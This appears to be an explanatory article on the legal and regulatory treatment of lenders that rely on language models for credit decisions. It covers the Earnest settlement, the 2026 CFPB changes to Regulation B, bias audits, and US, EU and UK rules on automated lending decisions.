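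Professional reviewers may do better when they have information that the model lacks. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and decision tasks tended to show losses. Combinations did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI. Lending staff might be more accurate than the model if they call an employer or check a bank statement, but probably not if they only reread the same 20 facts.

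Lenders also have a financial reason to discourage leniency. Under the five-to-one rule, overturning refusals avoids a loss only if at least five in six of the approved applicants repay. If 75% repaid, the reviewer would help three reliable borrowers for every one who defaulted, but the lender would still lose money.

### The Earnest settlement

Human discretion was part of the problem in Massachusetts's case against the student lender Earnest. The refinancing model at the centre of the case began as a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office presents the case as one about AI in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The office's settlement with Earnest, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, mentions no language model and defines an AI model as "any algorithmic program or tool" that Earnest used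 for automated lending decisions.

According to the state, Earnest's underwriters could override the model's decisions and prices until 2018. They had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no policy on how to balance them and no practice for recording exceptions. An applicant with a job at a top law firm could get a discount that the score did not support. Some applicants with similar finances received different outcomes, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

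The automated part had separate faults. Until September 2017 the scorecard used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than White ones. Until June 2023 another rule automatically refused anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder, without considering whether they could repay. Staff sometimes gave applicants an inaccurate reason because the true one was missing from a drop-down menu.

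The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Software trained this way can turn an employee's unexplained choice into a rule for future applicants.

Earnest denied the allegations but settled. It agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the college default rate and college rankings, and end the automatic refusals. It must also test its models for fair lending every year, identify events that call for extra tests (a model update is one suggested example), and record each model's prediction and how staff used it. A lender would find these terms hard to meet with a rented language model that the provider can change without notice. The settlement also calls for methods to ensure that Earnest uses interpretable models, which would favour a logistic regression over a model that returns one word.

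### The case for wider access to credit

Refusals by cautious lenders also harm people, and better information could prevent some of those refusals. In the July 2026 speech *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, argued that AI could extend credit to more people as lenders use more kinds of data (Bowman, 2026). Bowman gave the example of people with poor or no credit history whose cash flow is enough to repay a loan, and also warned against rules that would keep smaller banks from using new technology.

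In an invented example, a lender sees 1,000 applicants without a credit history, of whom 200 would default. Their average risk is 20%, above the 16.7% threshold, so the lender refuses them all. Bank statements then show that 600 have a steady surplus and a 10% risk, while the other 400 have a 35% risk. The lender approves the 600. Of these, 540 repay a loan they could not have had before, and 60 default on theirs.

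The benefit in this example comes from the bank statements, and a fitted classifier could use the same information. A language model might help in two ways without deciding who gets the loan. It could sort thousands of untidy transaction descriptions into wages, rent and debt payments, and it could lower the cost of assessing each application, which matters most for small loans with little profit.

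Bowman did not say how many more people AI had helped to borrow, and acknowledged that AI raises greater legal difficulties in credit decisions than in other uses. The speech cites a 2019 statement by federal agencies, but that statement concerns alternative data and predates today's language models. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr considered how AI could affect inequality at the same conference, according to FindKnowDo's *Two Fed Views on AI*.

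The loan tests give the argument some support. The decision model Jev had some ability to rank applicants without any past outcomes, which could help a lender entering a market where it has few records. But adding a language model's reading of borrowers' own descriptions barely improved the ranking. All the Lending Club loans in both tests had been approved, so they cannot show how well either method would judge the people wider access is meant to reach.

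## What the law requires of lenders

Congress has passed no law on AI in lending, so a US lender that refuses someone because a language model answered "bad" must follow older laws on discrimination and refusal notices. Since July 2026, the main federal rule on credit discrimination has covered unequal treatment but not neutral practices with unequal effects. The European Union forbids important decisions made without human involvement, with some exceptions. The United Kingdom now allows most such decisions if the applicant can have a person review the result.

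### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 and widened in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have used their rights under federal consumer credit law. Regulation B contains the detailed rules.

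Regulation B lets a lender score applicants by age only in an "empirically derived" system, meaning one that analysts developed and validated statistically on past applicants. Even then, the system can't count old age against anyone. In any other system, the lender may use age only to judge something relevant to repayment, such as whether the loan will outlast the applicant's income from work. A language model that has seen none of the lender's past loans is not empirically derived under this definition. A US lender that copied the German credit prompt, which states the applicant's age, would have trouble showing how the model used it.

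Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intent. From 1977, Regulation B recognised both. Under its "effects test", a neutral practice that disadvantaged a protected group could be illegal unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

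That test would have worked as follows for a hypothetical lender whose model reads each applicant's ZIP code. A thousand people apply from mostly minority areas and a thousand from mostly White ones.

| Version of the model | Refused, minority areas | Refused, White areas | Default rate among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ZIP code | 300 | 200 | 6% |
| Without ZIP code | 230 | 205 | 6% |

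An applicant would first cite the gap of 10 percentage points in refusal rates. The lender could reply that ZIP codes help predict default. The applicant could then point to the second version, which has the same default rate but a gap of only 2.5 points, and the lender would probably lose.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this test in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22 and effective from July 21. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* quotes the new wording, under which neutral criteria break the rule only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait. Whether the invented lender broke the rule now depends on why it included the ZIP code, and the better version of its model matters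 only as a hint about motive.

Under the same rule, Cooley explains, for-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special-purpose credit programme. A bank whose model refuses too many Black applicants therefore can't offset this with a programme reserved for them.

### The bureau's reasoning and the critics' reply

The bureau's main argument is about ECOA's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of the people acting, and when this reading fits the law's purpose. The employment law behind *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact, forbids practices that "adversely affect" a worker's status because of race. ECOA, which has no such phrase,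 forbids lenders to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race. According to KPMG (2026), the bureau concluded that these words do not refer to effects.

In some cases, the Court found that a provision covered disparate impact even though it did not refer to effects. The CFPB replies that in those cases a closely connected provision did refer to effects, which made the word "discriminate" ambiguous. It says ECOA has no such provision.

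The Act's legislative history supports the effects test. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote Regulation B, based the effects test entirely on this history. The bureau does not dispute the contents of the reports but gives them less weight than the text of the Act.

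The bureau also had practical concerns that lenders might consider race when designing their policies, to prevent uneven results, and that they might pass up new or cheaper methods because they could not predict the effect on each group. The first concern has some basis, because Cook and Kazinnik's adjustment to a model's internal calculations required the lender to know each applicant's race. But the hypothetical lender above could reduce its gap just by deleting the ZIP code.

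NCLC replies that *Griggs* interpreted the same words, "on the basis of". That phrase appears in the Court's opinion, but the employment law itself uses "because of" and also refers to adverse effects, which ECOA does not, and this weakens the comparison. NCLC's argument from history is stronger. Congress amended ECOA repeatedly over nearly 50 years without changing the effects test, and in 1994 the Justice Department and seven other agencies jointly recognised claims based on it.

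Congress's silence is stronger evidence of approval if courts had already allowed disparate-impact claims. In the housing case, the Supreme Court gave weight to the fact that every federal appeals court to consider the question had allowed such claims before Congress amended the law. NCLC describes a similar record for ECOA. The CFPB maintains that no court has specifically decided the question under ECOA. If that is right, Congress's silence is weaker evidence that it approved of disparate-impact claims under that law.

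About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal. Most opposed it, and many argued that the effects test matters more as lenders adopt AI. This argument applies particularly to language models, because the audits found gaps that can arise without any lender intending them. The bureau responded to policy objections by saying that policy cannot override the law.

### The challenge in court

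On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI sued the bureau. BLDS and SolasAI help lenders test their models for bias, so they have a commercial stake in the old rule. The plaintiffs argue that the new rule contradicts the Act and that the bureau followed an unlawful procedure. The National Fair Housing Alliance warns that the change raises the risk of harm from lenders' algorithms as well as their policies.

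The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, so lenders are subject to it now. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog from the law firm Ballard Spahr, the two sides will finish filing their arguments on January 12, 2027. The blog predicts that the loser will appeal and that the case will reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well agree with the bureau.

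An applicant who is refused a loan doesn't have to wait for that ruling to sue under ECOA for disparate impact. Since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so the applicant could try to persuade the judge that the bureau is wrong. However, ECOA protects a lender that acted in good faith in conformity with an official rule, even if a court later strikes that rule down. If the plaintiffs win in 2027, the ruling might therefore do little for people who were refused loans in 2026.

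### A model that refuses more people from minority areas

In the neighbourhood audit by Agarwal and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B refused applications for homes in minority areas more often than otherwise identical applications for homes in White areas. Whether a lender using such a model would break the law depends largely on what the lender puts in the prompt.

The audit's prompt gave each neighbourhood's minority population as a percentage. A mortgage lender that did the same would face serious legal risk even under the new rule. Regulation B's official commentary has long treated the race of a neighbourhood's other residents as a prohibited basis when a home in that neighbourhood secures the loan. It has also long held that disparate treatment is illegal even without a conscious intent to discriminate, so the lender could not defend itself by showing that nobody on its staff meant to discriminate.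 Matched pairs of applications that differed only in that percentage but got different decisions would be strong evidence against it.

The lender might delete the percentage but leave the address, and the model might still refuse more people from minority areas. The prompt would no longer mention race, so Regulation B would cover the difference in refusal rates only if the lender had intentionally designed or applied the address as a proxy for race. A language model has no intention in the legal sense, and the lender may have included the address only because it was on the form.

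The harder case is a lender that tests its system, finds the gap and keeps using it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a constitutional case from 1979, the Supreme Court held that choosing a policy despite its known harm to women is different from choosing it because of that harm. If courts read the bureau's new wording in the same way, this lender would comply with Regulation B. Its test results could still serve as evidence of a motive against it, which gives lenders a reason not to test.

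The same gap in the rule affects more ordinary records. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in lending. A lender that uses these records only to predict repayment now faces little risk under Regulation B, no matter how uneven the results are.

### What remains under housing and state law

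The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans, because the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling was about that Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but an agency can't overturn a Supreme Court decision. The Act covers loans to buy, build, repair or improve a home, and other loans secured by a home. It protects families with children and disabled people, whom ECOA does not list, but not older people.

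These claims are not easy to win, because the Court required plaintiffs to identify the particular policy that causes a gap, not just show that one exists. A plaintiff could point to a feature such as ZIP code and its weight in a fitted classifier, but might have to test a language model by rerunning applications with and without the address. That test would need the lender's exact prompt and the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

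Credit cards, car loans and most personal loans fall outside the Fair Housing Act, and disparate-impact claims about them depend mainly on state law. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination law, but not all of these laws cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. A lender could therefore use the same model and prompt for car loans in two states and break the law in only one of them.

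Some states have also passed laws on automated decisions in general. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the broadest, would have required lenders to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, give reasons for adverse decisions and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. The legislature delayed it to June 30, 2026, then replaced it that May with a narrower law due to take effect in January 2027. Samayoa (2026), in *Colorado just blinked on AI and we're going to pay for it*, objects that describing an AI's role in plain language does not explain its reasoning. Loan applicants lose less than people applying for jobs or housing, because federal law already entitles refused borrowers to the principal reasons. But no federal law gives them the human appeal that Colorado's original Act would have provided.

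California's rules on automated decisions also explicitly include lending and apply from January 2027. They will probably affect banks less than other businesses, because the state privacy law they are based on exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

### How bank supervisors treat language models

Discrimination law deals with how a model treats different groups. Bank supervisors are also concerned with whether the model works. From 2011 their main guidance on models was SR 11-7, which described how banks should develop, validate and monitor them. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13.

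The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance covers a bank's logistic regression but not a language model that makes the same decision. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, including an appendix on their compliance with the law.

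One argument for leaving language models out of SR 11-7, made by a writer in American Banker, is that it was designed for conventional statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful use of them. The same writer also sees a danger in removing a framework without replacing it, because examiners will still ask questions and banks will not know what answers they expect.

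Much of the older approach still applies to credit labels. Comparing predictions with outcomes, checking calibration and retesting after a change work the same way whether a probability comes from a regression or a language model. Generative AI needs additional tests, such as rewording the prompt, which should be added to the guidance rather than treated as grounds for exempting the model from it.

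The three agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In May, the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) still described the request as forthcoming. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee meanwhile made their own request, and the campaign group Better Markets (2026) responded to it in August.

The OCC then filled part of the gap by itself with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a November 4 bulletin that introduced a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use "super intelligence". Following an executive order, the agency now uses this term for what US law calls artificial intelligence, so it includes today's language models and does not imply a machine that surpasses people. The framework explicitly covers credit decisions. The OCC says it applies mostly to generative AI and to agents,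 which are AI systems that can take actions themselves.

The framework has 16 components, including human oversight, testing, vendor risk and compliance. Examiners can classify a system by the potential consequences of its failure, how much authority the bank gives it and how closely people supervise it, which matter more than its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that logic, a model that gives a one-word answer would rank as high-risk if the bank's software acts on the answer directly, and lower if it only helps staff write a memo.

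The OCC's framework doesn't require banks to meet a new standard. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for them. Its language is permissive throughout. For example, a bank's controls "could" become stricter as the possible harm grows.

Better Markets criticized the OCC's AI guidance for banks in a fact sheet published on November 23. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's main complaint, that the guidance leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending and does not address the risk that a model will refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, who leads the group's work on AI, asks how a bank can call its processes credible if it can't explain a refusal. Regulation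 B already requires banks to give reasons, so the complaint is about whether examiners will check them. In a longer report, Better Markets called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse decision made with AI.

Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, further criticizes the framework for omitting the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks. The framework does have a component on governance and accountability, and one of its aims is to establish who is accountable for each system, but that is not the same as holding the board responsible. Basil also says the OCC is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate kind of risk, which he argues affects the limits and controls that banks set. This is partly true, since the framework instructs examiners not to treat AI as a separate category but also refers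 to "SI risk" and provides tiers for ranking it.

### European Union: limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. The regulation includes refusal of credit as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender relying on the contract or consent exception must let the applicant put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A stricter limit applies to race and other sensitive data, so an automated lender could almost never use a prompt that states race.

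The Court of Justice held in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), that a score on which a lender relies heavily is itself an automated decision. This article therefore applies even when one company calculates the score and another decides whether to lend. In that case, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the company described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

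The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice reasoned that a narrow reading would leave applicants without protection. SCHUFA would owe them no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling fits a one-word answer even better than a score. A bank can choose its own cut-off for a score, but a vendor that supplies only "good" or "bad" has already chosen it. If the bank normally follows the word, the vendor has made the decision and needs one of the three exceptions. Having an employee accept every answer would not change this. A bank that runs the model itself bears the duties alone. A court would look at whether its staff had any real influence on the outcome.

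A newer law closes much of the remaining gap. The revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since November 20, 2026 to most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not to mortgages. Its right to human intervention covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing, not just those that are fully automated. The applicant can therefore use it even if a loan officer read the file. It has three parts:

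- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing
- the chance to give their own point of view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision.

A lender that refuses someone credit must also tell them that it used automated processing and how they can contest the result. This requirement comes from a directive, which each country implements through its own law, so procedures and penalties differ.

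The directive also requires a lender to base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other economic circumstances, and it prohibits the use of data from social networks. A faulty prompt template could breach the accuracy requirement for every applicant at once. The German benchmark prompt, for example, described a homeowner as having no known property.

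### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but never those that profile people, as a credit assessment does. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to December 2, 2027.

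The Act places most duties on a system's provider, normally its developer. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The lender, as the user of the system, must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the lender is using it. The lender must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use, a duty that otherwise falls mainly on public bodies.

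A lender that writes its own credit prompt for a general-purpose model could have the duties of both a provider and a deployer. Under the Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. Typing "Respond with only either 'good' or 'bad'" into a general chatbot and acting on the reply would probably qualify. The lender would then have to document the model's accuracy without having seen its training data. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

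The Act also gives applicants a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. For consumer loans, the GDPR and the directive usually do. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a sceptical essay, cites research showing that the most popular explanation methods cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. SHAP values, for example, describe the model and not the borrower. Explanations therefore help applicants find errors in their data more than errors in the prediction, so the right to a human review also matters.

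EU law also covers unequal effects. Since 2000 the Racial Equality Directive has forbidden neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage in access to services, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. This is close to the test that the CFPB has removed.

### United Kingdom: permission with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the European Union, including the general ban on fully automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that ban with safeguards, in force since February 5, 2026. A lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions unless the decision uses sensitive data such as race or health. The lender must tell applicants about the automated decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

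These safeguards apply when a decision involves no "meaningful" human involvement. The Act does not specify how much is enough, though it requires lenders to consider how far profiling produced the result. Human involvement is clearly meaningful when an employee calls the applicant's employer and sometimes overturns the model, and clearly not when the employee approves 200 answers an hour. The law is less clear about a reviewer who reads the file but almost always follows the model's label, which is the most likely arrangement in a busy lending department. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling on such questions but do not have to follow it.

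The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending, said in 2025 that it did not plan to write extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach as too passive and called for practical guidance by the end of the year.

Existing rules apply even when a lender relies on a model's one-word answer. Before lending, a firm has to consider both the risk that the customer won't repay and whether repaying would seriously harm their finances. A lender's own cost table leaves out the borrower's loss, and an answer of "good" is no evidence that anyone considered it. The FCA's Consumer Duty also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. At banks and many other firms, a named senior manager is personally accountable for the area in which the model operates.

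Since 2024, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has had principles for managing model risk at banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The principles cover AI models, which the US guidance of April 2026 does not.

The Equality Act 2010 forbids neutral practices that disadvantage people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, unless they are a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A UK lender whose model refused more people from minority areas would have to justify the difference, even if it was unintended. The Act makes an exception for age, which financial firms may use to assess risk if they rely on relevant information from a reasonable source. A language model's learned associations about 58-year-olds in general would be a weak example of such information.

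### One "bad" answer under three sets of rules

Suppose a 58-year-old woman applies for an unsecured personal loan of 6,000 in local currency, to be repaid over 48 months. The lender's prompt includes her age, income, debts and address. A language model outputs "bad", and an employee clicks "accept" to confirm that result without opening her file. The table shows the lender's legal duties to her in December 2026.

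| Duty | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the automated assessment | No general federal duty | Yes | Yes |
| Explain the refusal | Principal reasons, in the notice or on request | Explanation of the assessment, on request | Information about the decision, and about its logic on request |
| Provide a human review | No federal duty | On request | On request |
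| Justify unequal effects by race | Under some state laws | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model | No enforceable federal standard for generative AI | AI Act duties from December 2027 | General FCA rules, and model risk principles for some banks |

In the European Union, the first duty depends little on the employee, because the directive covers any assessment that involves automated processing. In the United Kingdom, the safeguards apply because the employee's click involved no judgement. They would not apply if the lender's staff had really considered the file. In the United States, the duties are the same whether a person or a machine refused the applicant.

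The one-word answer causes the most trouble for the second duty, because neither the word nor a reason the model writes afterwards is reliable evidence of what decided the case. Rerunning the application with changed facts would help the lender meet this duty under all three sets of rules. If no change to the facts reverses the answer but swapping the order of the two labels does, the lender has no truthful reason to give the applicant under any of them. It should withdraw the refusal and assess her again by another method.

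If an applicant asks for a review, a European or British lender has to assign someone with the authority to change the result. That person could ask for payslips and bank statements, which the model wasn't given. A US lender may offer the same review but doesn't have to. If it doesn't, the applicant's main alternative is to apply elsewhere, possibly to a lender that uses the same model.

To claim discrimination, the applicant would first need evidence, and a single refusal provides almost none because she can't see how the model treated applicants from other areas. In the United States, the Fair Housing Act doesn't help her because the loan is not for a home. Her best federal argument may be her age, because the lender used it in a system that was not derived from past loans. If the model also refuses more people from areas like hers, she could challenge that under the law of some states.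 In the European Union or the United Kingdom, she could require the lender to justify the pattern once she had shown that it existed. Showing that would probably take a regulator or a campaign group with access to many more applications.
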